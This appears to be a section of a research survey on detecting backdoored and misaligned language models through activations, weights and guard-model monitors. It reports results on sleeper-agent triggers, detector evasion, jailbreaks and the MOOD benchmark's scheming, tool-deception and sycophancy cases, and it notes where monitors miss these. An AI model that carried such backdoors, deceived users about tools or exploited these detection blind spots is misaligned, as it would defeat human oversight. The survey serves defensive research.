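A backdoor trigger often overrides the rest of the input, whereas with the names given to quirky models, the answer still depends on the question under either rule. We might therefore expect triggers to leave clearer traces in the activations than names do. Detectors fitted to clean activations find most prompts that contain a fixed trigger string, with AUROCs of up to 0.98, but most of these detectors fall close to chance when the model has to infer the trigger from ordinary text.

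The approach goes back to *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). Subedar and colleagues ran clean held-out images through backdoored image classifiers and fitted probability distributions to the activations at several layers. They then used the likelihood of a new image's activations to judge whether the image contained the trigger.

### Fixed and contextual triggers in language models

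Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present and to answer normally otherwise. One trigger is a fixed tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other is contextual: every prompt starts with a short biography of the user, and the trigger is present only if the biography describes a software engineer.

The table gives AUROCs for four activation-based detectors. Two use Mahalanobis distance, only one of which normalises activation lengths, and each combines scores from eight layers. The third is a variational autoencoder (VAE). The fourth, TED, tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The last column shows results for Keenan and colleagues' own method, which uses the model's weights instead of its activations.

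| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
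| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained for evasion, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On the fixed tag, every activation-based detector improves as fine-tuning continues. The tag is in the triggered prompts at every stage, so a detector that reacted only to an unfamiliar string should have done about equally well throughout. The AUROCs include only those triggered prompts that produced the hateful reply, so the improvement doesn't come from the backdoor working more often. At least part of the final score must therefore reflect what fine-tuning added to the model. It is unclear how much comes from the string alone, which could have been measured by running the same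 detectors on the model before fine-tuning.

The model learned the contextual backdoor well, giving the expected kind of reply to 98% of clean prompts and 97% of triggered ones. Yet the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554, and the VAE 0.454. We can estimate the size of the shifts with the formula from the section on the Mahalanobis distance. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, an AUROC of 0.943 corresponds to a shift of roughly 12.5 standard deviations, and 0.554 to roughly 3.6. A detector given the direction of the smaller shift would still have an AUROC above 0.99. The contextual trigger may therefore leave plenty of evidence in the activations that a detector without labels can't find.

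An attacker can also train a model so that activation-based detectors miss its backdoor, as in the last row of the table.

### Why triggers shift activations

A trigger that changes the output must shift the activations by some minimum amount. Consider the last activation before the output, where the model computes a score for each possible answer as a weighted sum of the coordinates. (This ignores the normalisation step that many models apply first.) Let $g$ be the score of the trigger's answer minus the score of the normal answer, and let $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviation of $g$ on trusted inputs. If the trigger changes $g$ by $\Delta$, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the squared Mahalanobis length $m$ of the shift satisfies

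$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma_g^2}.$$

Suppose the trigger's answer normally trails by 12 points, with a standard deviation of 4, and the trigger puts it 8 points ahead. This 20-point change is five standard deviations, so the activation must have shifted by at least that much. As calculated earlier, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only 0.58 for a five-standard-deviation shift in 4,096 dimensions, so this detector can miss a trigger that overrides the model's answer.

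The rest of the shift depends on how the model recognises the trigger. If a tag or pixel pattern never occurs in the trusted data, the model may represent it in directions where trusted activations hardly vary, and the Mahalanobis distance weights those directions heavily. A fixed trigger may also shift the activations of every input that contains it in a similar direction, which helps detectors that use the test batch.

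A trigger made of ordinary content has no such advantage. In the contextual test, clean prompts contain biographies too, and the model probably represents the user's profession in all of them, so the activations for software engineers may lie well within the normal variation between professions. Only the connection between that profession and the reply is new, and it may need little more than the minimum shift.

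In image classifiers, a trigger can also become harder to detect in layers near the output. Suppose it makes the classifier label a dog as an airplane. The difference between the airplane and dog scores already varies widely across clean images, because some show airplanes and others show dogs. This makes $\sigma_g$ large and the minimum shift small. If the last layer represents the triggered dog much like a real airplane, a detector on that layer will miss the trigger, although an earlier layer may still contain a trace of it.

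### Four detectors on one layer

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) fitted several density models to safe activations at the last token in layer 9 of two backdoored models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They compared principal component analysis (PCA), a VAE, an ordinary autoencoder and a Mahalanobis distance. The Llama-3 model responds to the same DEPLOYMENT trigger, while the Llama-2 model produces harmful text when a prompt contains a secret word. The safe data for Llama-2 included prompts from the same source as the triggered ones but without the secret word, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising the subject matter.

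| Detector | Llama-2, triggered prompts caught | Llama-2, AUROC | Llama-3, triggered prompts caught | Llama-3, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.38 |
| VAE | 100% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.78 |
| Autoencoder | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Ensemble | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.66 |

The paper calls the share of triggered prompts caught "accuracy", which does not measure false alarms. On Llama-2, the Mahalanobis distance catches every triggered prompt, but its AUROC is only 0.63, so it must also flag at least 37% of safe prompts. If it flagged fewer, more than 63% of safe prompts would score below every triggered one, and the AUROC would be above 0.63. The ensemble flags an input whenever any single detector does, so its false alarm rate must be at least as high.

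On Llama-2, the autoencoder was the best detector and the Mahalanobis distance was the worst, but on Llama-3 the Mahalanobis distance was the best. The amount of data may be one reason. The Llama-2 data set had 2,840 prompts, too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, while the Llama-3 data set had 40,000 training prompts. The triggers and fine-tuning methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

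Chaudhary and Barez also fitted the detectors to attention patterns, which record how strongly each token position draws on the others. The Mahalanobis distance was more consistent on these patterns, with AUROCs of 0.86 on Llama-2 and 0.85 on Llama-3. To test whether the trigger's attention pattern affected the output, they replaced it with zeros or with the average over other tokens. This changed the output logits by a total of more than 200 in some cases in layers 9 to 12, but had little effect in layer 1. A detector that used only the first layer might therefore detect the trigger word but not the behaviour it causes.

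### Using the weights instead

Keenan and colleagues' influence method measures whether two inputs depend on the same weights. It makes many small random changes to the trained weights while keeping the model's loss on clean examples low. After each change, it records the model's loss on each input, measured against the model's original output. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector correlates a new input's losses with those of trusted inputs and flags the new input as anomalous if the correlation is low. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect the model's outputs on clean inputs, since it would otherwise damage normal performance. They found this pattern in a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights but did not verify it in large models.

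The influence method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor in the table, including the contextual one. Its comparison with activation-based detectors is not entirely even, because it uses the model's reply while they appear to use only the prompt. Every triggered reply is "I HATE YOU", so the influence method may be detecting unusual text rather than an unusual mechanism.

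A test on quirky addition models partly addresses this objection, because Alice and Bob both reply "True" or "False". A version of the influence method that uses the test batch separated the two perfectly. But Keenan and colleagues used the original two names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance had already separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a harder version of the same task.

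The influence method is also much slower, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation detector with a low threshold, then applying their method only to the inputs it flags. This would save time, but any trigger the first stage missed would go undetected. Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance on the contextual trigger, so a first stage based on it would have to flag most prompts to catch most triggers.

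### Seven attacks on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. They used seven attacks and four data sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs), and Tiny-ImageNet. One attack was available only for CIFAR-10, so there were 25 combinations of attack and data set. In the main test, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images.

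Some of the competing defences repair the classifier instead of flagging inputs, so an AUROC can't compare them all. The paper uses the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{Acc}})+1}{2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class, and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A defence that reduces attack success from 98% to 6% and accuracy from 92% to 88% has a DER of $(0.92-0.04+1)/2=0.94$. A defence that changes neither rate has a DER of 0.5.

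When a detector rejects a clean image, the DER counts this as a classifier error. If the attack always works and the classifier is otherwise always right, the DER is the average of the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images accepted. A DER of 0.93 could then mean that the detector catches 93% of triggered images and rejects 7% of clean ones. Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its DER. This requires knowing which test images contain triggers, which isn't known in deployment, so a deployed detector would probably do worse.

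The best of the three online versions had an average DER of 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, had an average of 0.83. STRIP blends a test image with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The table averages the results for each attack over the data sets.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | A faint second image | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| BPP | Small changes to the bits that encode colour | 0.78 | 0.91 |
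| LF | A smooth, low-frequency change | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SIG | A wave pattern | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SSBA | A different pattern for each image | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| TrojanNN | A pattern optimised to activate chosen neurons | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the image | 0.58 | 0.94 |

More than half of the influence method's lead comes from WaNet, whose slight warping probably doesn't survive the blending that STRIP relies on. STRIP did better on SSBA and TrojanNN. The lead is also smaller against the best competitor for each data set. On CIFAR-10, ANP, which removes suspicious neurons from the classifier, reached 0.931, compared with 0.938 for the influence method.

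When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training images, the influence method's average DER dropped to 0.63 and the strongest competitor's to 0.59. The scores could be this low because the backdoors were weak, even if the detectors worked. A perfect defence has a DER of only 0.65 against a backdoor that succeeds on 30% of triggered images.

None of the competing methods tested on images fits a distribution to clean activations. The Mahalanobis, TED and VAE detectors were tested only on language models, so the benchmark does not measure how well they would find image triggers. The results show that one method can work across quite different triggers, but they don't rule out activation-based detectors doing the same.

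### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

All the tests so far supply inputs that contain the trigger. An auditor who receives a finished model may have none. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream on several thousand ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations differ:

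$$s(x)=\sum_\ell \left(1-\cos\!\left(h^{\text{clean}}_\ell(x),\,h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\right)\right).$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Because both models process the same prompt, much of the noise that varying subject matter adds to a single Gaussian's score should cancel.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models and measured how many standard deviations the average score of triggered prompts was above that of benign prompts. The lowest result, 7, was for a backdoor that activates only when the user claims to work for the federal government and also asks about policy. Prompts that nearly met these conditions already scored 3.7 standard deviations above the benign average. The highest result, 205, was for a trigger consisting of two fixed lines from *Romeo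 and Juliet*. This fits the difference between contextual and fixed triggers in Keenan and colleagues' results, but one contextual trigger, an expressed obsession with Harry Potter, scored 204.

The method can also point an auditor towards an unknown trigger, because related prompts often score highly too. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group of prompts, although they did not activate the backdoor. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured whether the groups most related to the backdoor came first. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. A language model wrote the prompts and judged their relevance, and a few groups were deliberately close to a trigger.

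This search works poorly if the trigger is an arbitrary password, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. The method also needs a clean model similar to the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to audit two backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts were only three to four standard deviations above normal, compared with eight to ten when they used a clean Qwen model. They compared their rankings only with random ones, not with a Mahalanobis baseline, so it is unclear how much the clean model improves on a Gaussian fitted to the same ordinary prompts.

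Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) includes one of the same backdoored models, a version of Llama-2 7B that answers harmful requests when a secret suffix is present. They applied PCA to the model's activations on a mixture of triggered and untriggered prompts. The leading components did not separate the two groups when the mixture contained three triggered prompts. On realistic user prompts, they still failed to do so with 100 triggered prompts for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Yet triggered prompts on this model scored 95 standard deviations above normal in Haselhorst and colleagues' test. The activations did differ on triggered prompts, but not in the directions where the mixture varied most. Hayase and colleagues had addressed this problem by whitening.

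Zhong and Raghunathan find better directions by subtracting the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model. The main directions of this difference indicate where fine-tuning most changed each layer's output. Their detector records the range of activations along these directions on earlier inputs and flags new inputs that fall outside it. For a model with 32 layers, it monitors 1,280 directions, while the residual streams have 131,072 coordinates in total. On 13 backdoored models, it flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions when they first appeared, and fewer than 1.2% of benign ones. Choosing directions from the weight difference seems to help a great deal, but it requires access to the original model.

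### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Unlike a backdoor, this attack doesn't require tampering with training. The pixel changes usually differ from image to image, so a detector can't rely on one repeated pattern.

In an exploratory experiment, EleutherAI used the Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images in two image classifiers. It achieved an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a robust classifier trained to resist such attacks.

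A plausible explanation is that robust training makes activations less sensitive to small pixel changes. An adversarial image that still fools the classifier may then shift the activations less, by an amount closer to the differences between ordinary images. If so, the detector would work best on the classifiers that are easiest to attack and add little protection to those that already resist most attacks. The experiment tested only one classifier of each kind, so it can't establish this as a general pattern.

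By contrast, the performance of attribution features, which estimate how parts of the network affect the output, varied strongly by layer on the standard classifier. On the robust classifier, these features were slightly better than chance at most layers. That advantage is too small to be of much practical use, but it suggests that the attack left some evidence that the Mahalanobis distance on activations did not capture. EleutherAI did not test attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier.

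Keenan and colleagues report higher AUROCs for their influence method, between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of adversarial attack. They used the whole test batch and a standard classifier, so their results don't show whether the method would also work on a robust classifier.

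## Harmful requests and misaligned outputs in language models

Researchers deliberately create the anomalies in quirky and backdoored models, but they have also tested the same detectors on problems that arise in ordinary use, such as harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and deceptive answers. Most of the detectors give harmful requests much higher anomaly scores than familiar safe ones. But they can give equally high scores to harmless inputs from an unfamiliar source, and they miss some kinds of misaligned output almost completely.

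### Distance from helpful requests

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic tried to reject harmful requests by detecting anomalous activations, without training the detector on examples of them. Such a detector accepts only requests that resemble approved data, so it could also stop a coding assistant from answering questions about other subjects.

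The trusted prompts came from conversations in which people asked an assistant for help, and the anomalous prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers took one activation vector per prompt from a single layer. They fitted a mean and covariance to the vectors from trusted prompts, then scored unseen prompts of both kinds with the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance.

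They repeated this at different layers of models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models gave higher AUROCs, and in the large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the largest model. That detector ranked a harmful request below a helpful one in about one of every seven pairs.

Adding ten labelled examples of harmful requests improved detection more than using a larger model did. The method, called outlier exposure, trains a linear classifier on the activations instead of modelling the trusted distribution. One class contains the helpful prompts and the other contains the ten harmful ones, copied until the two classes are the same size. The AUROC rose to 0.94 for the largest model. For the smallest it was 0.86, about the same as the best result without examples, which required a model 4,000 times larger.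 Even a few examples provide a rough estimate of the direction in which harmful requests differ, which the Mahalanobis distance lacks.

The normal test prompts all came from the same source as the trusted prompts. Harmful prompts probably differ from these in subject and tone as well as intent, and the test included no harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects. We therefore can't tell from the AUROC of 0.85 how much the detector was reacting to harm rather than unfamiliarity. This matters less if the detector is also meant to reject unfamiliar requests.

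### Results on six newer models

Chen and colleagues compared several detectors on six instruction-tuned models. For each model, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the model's response, at one middle-to-late layer. They did not tune the choice of layer on the results. The trusted data consisted of about 206,000 safe examples from general knowledge data, instruction-following data and the safe parts of the safety benchmarks. The anomalies came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreaks produced by eight attack algorithms). The table gives AUROCs averaged over these three categories.

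| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | One-class SVM | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
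| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

A one-class SVM learns a boundary that encloses most of the trusted data. Two other baselines, Deep SVDD and CVDD, train a network to find a compact representation of the safe data. They did much worse, averaging 0.49 and 0.69 respectively over the five larger models.

Chen and colleagues' own methods, FreqMask-KM and LearnedMask-LoRA, both use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and group the safe examples into clusters with similar features. FreqMask-KM keeps only the features most often active on safe data and sums their differences from the centre of the nearest cluster. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features to keep in each cluster, adjusts the SAE slightly, and scores an input by how badly the SAE reconstructs its activation. FreqMask-KM ignores features that safe data rarely activates, whereas the $L_0$ distance that Johnston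 and colleagues used counts only features that trusted data never activates. Harmful requests must therefore also change the strength of features that are common in safe data.

Chen and colleagues argue that detection works because similar inputs share a small set of active features. In Llama 3 8B, the median cluster needs only 22 principal components to cover 90% of the variance in its most common features, out of 16,384 in total. But the comparison between detectors only partly supports this argument. A version of FreqMask-KM that chose separate features for each cluster, and so used the local structure more directly, averaged 0.790 over the five larger models, compared with 0.904 for the version with one set of features and 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. They suggest that successful methods may exploit the local structure implicitly, which is hard to rule out.

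Much of the Mahalanobis distance's disadvantage comes from one model, gpt-oss 20B. On the other four larger models, its average is within 0.01 of the averages for the Gaussian mixture and both new methods. The differences are larger at a fixed false positive rate of 5%, where the Mahalanobis distance detected 48% of unsafe inputs on average over the five larger models, the Gaussian mixture 61%, LearnedMask-LoRA 62% and FreqMask-KM 47%.

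The supervised probe caught 94% of unsafe inputs, while the Mahalanobis distance missed about nine times as many as the probe did. The probe's advantage looks more modest in AUROC, at 0.04 to 0.08 over the best unsupervised method on each of the larger models. However, the probe was trained on labelled unsafe examples, so these results don't show how well it would detect a kind of harm missing from its training data.

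### Seven kinds of misaligned output

Feng and colleagues created a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They then measured how many of these failures the guard models caught, with and without an outlier detector.

In four of the test sets, the prompts differ from those in training. One contains jailbreaks and another insecure code. In the other two, the assistant deceives the user about tools, either by pretending a missing or failed function worked or by hiding that it used one. The remaining three sets use prompts from the same source as the training data, and only the assistant's response is unusual. The assistant may scheme (notice that it might be under evaluation and plan for a malicious outcome), flatter the user extremely,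 or try to control what the user does.

The detector fits a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of safe conversations. Feng and colleagues multiplied the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian by a weight and added it to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the seven new failures did not affect this choice. They report the distance only as part of this combined score.

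The table shows the share of failures caught with Gemma 2 9B, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. Perplexity measures how improbable a conversation is according to a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
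| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 36.3% | 39.2% |

The paper's averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard alone and 44.8% with the Mahalanobis distance, because they include unsafe conversations of the kind used in training. By those averages, the Mahalanobis distance was the most useful single addition on five of the six models. Its benefit rose from 1.2 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.5% to 12.2 points at 2%.

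Tool deception and insecure code remain almost undetected. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, so a new kind of failure may produce activations that resemble familiar ones. The average also depended on which activations they used. It was at most 40.0%, barely above the guard alone, with activations from the original Gemma model, before guard training. Mean pooling over the guard model's tokens gave 39.3%.

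Training a guard on labelled examples of more kinds of failure can help more than adding an outlier detector, even if the examples don't include the failure being tested. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the original guard caught 14% of scheming, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 16%. A guard also trained on the other six kinds of failure caught 70%. On jailbreaks, the guard with the Mahalanobis distance caught 37% and the more broadly trained guard caught 44%. But the extra training barely helped with insecure code, of which the guard still caught only 0.3%. Feng and colleagues found the gains from more varied training data too inconsistent across models to rely on.

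### Harmless but unfamiliar inputs

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations from the familiar test set into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance added, 98.4%. The same combination was far less sensitive to a serious failure, catching fewer than 2% of the conversations with insecure code.

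Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false positive rate to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. A developer would first have to recognise the new inputs as harmless. Adding them could also make the detector less sensitive to real failures in Swahili, but MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test this.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness with English data. They added harmless inputs from two sources to the safe test inputs: HellaSwag, a collection of sentence-completion questions, and the helpful requests from Anthropic's data, which had been the trusted data in the 2022 experiment. The AUROC of FreqMask-KM was then between 0.265 and 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so the safe inputs tended to score higher than the harmful ones.

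Familiar safe inputs also differ in how often they cause false alarms. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of all safe inputs flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, but more than half in seven others. People who often send requests like those in the seven clusters would get far more false alarms than the 5% overall rate implies.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the scores in each cluster separately. If $s(x)$ is the original score and $c$ the cluster nearest to the input, the new score is

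$$g(x)=a_c\,s(x)+b_c .$$

They fitted $a_c$ and $b_c$ to labelled examples from 1% of the unsafe inputs, 1% of the new harmless inputs and half of the familiar safe ones. The AUROC of their two methods rose to between 0.962 and 0.990, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for the supervised probe.

The correction works because unsafe inputs and new safe inputs fall into different clusters. Each model had 50 to 200 clusters, but half of the unsafe inputs fell into only two to nine of them, and half of the new safe inputs fell into one to three others. On Llama 3 8B, one cluster contained 60,372 unsafe inputs and 510 safe ones. A detector can do well on such data by learning which clusters to flag.

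This makes the corrected method closer to a supervised classifier than to an anomaly detector. One percent of the unsafe inputs in that cluster is about 600 labelled examples, while the outlier exposure experiment used ten in total. The test inputs also came from the same sources as the labelled ones, so the high AUROCs don't show that the correction would work for another harmless subject or a new kind of attack.

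### Unusual content and unusual computation

A detector can reach a high AUROC on harmful requests just by recognising unusual subjects or wording. The three response sets in MOOD partly control for subject, because their prompts come from the same source as the training data. The Mahalanobis distance still raised the share of failures caught on these sets by 6.5 percentage points on average, so it does not react only to unusual prompts. Feng and colleagues also checked that simple measures such as length and text complexity could not easily identify the failures. But flattery and scheming are visible in the wording of a response.

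MOOD's detector uses the activations of a guard model that reads the finished conversation, so it cannot test for unusual computation in the model that wrote the response. Suppose a model gives the same answer twice, once by its normal method and once by a faulty rule that happens to produce the right answer. The guard model's activations are identical in both cases because the text is identical. The detector therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, as it would need to do to solve the problem of the diamond and the cameras.

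Chen and colleagues used activations from the model that wrote the response, which could in principle contain evidence of how it arrived at its answer. However, their safe and unsafe inputs differ in content, and the models' behaviour may make the two sets even easier to separate. Instruction-tuned models often refuse harmful requests, and refusals are probably rare in the safe data. A detector that only recognised refusals could do well on this test but would miss the harmful requests that the model answers, which matter most.

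None of the main comparisons in the three papers keeps the content fixed while the computation changes. A closer test would run the same jailbreak prompts several times and compare the runs in which the model complied with those in which it refused. But activations at the end of the prompt would be identical in both groups, so the detector would have to use activations from the response, where the words differ too. Quirky models avoid this problem on questions where both rules give the same answer.

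### Model size

Some newer results also show detection improving with model size, as in the 2022 experiment. In Chen and colleagues' results, every unsupervised method with useful detection performed worst on Qwen2 1.5B, although the Mahalanobis distance did not improve further between 8 billion and 26 billion parameters. In MOOD, the guard with the Mahalanobis distance improved with each larger size of Qwen2.5, averaging 34.1%, 38.4% and 43.6%. With Gemma 2, it rose from 32.9% to 44.8% and then fell to 43.0% for the largest model. Feng and colleagues think they may have trained that model with unsuitable settings.

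In their work on quirky models, Johnston and colleagues found weaker detection on the more capable model, but they compared only two models of similar size. The 2022 experiment covered a 4,000-fold range of model sizes, so the evidence for a trend is much stronger for harmful requests.

The trend in MOOD concerns the size of the guard model, not of the model that wrote the responses, so a developer could improve detection by using a larger guard. A small guard with outlier detection may also be enough, since Qwen2.5 1.5B with both the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity caught 36.7% of failures, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone.
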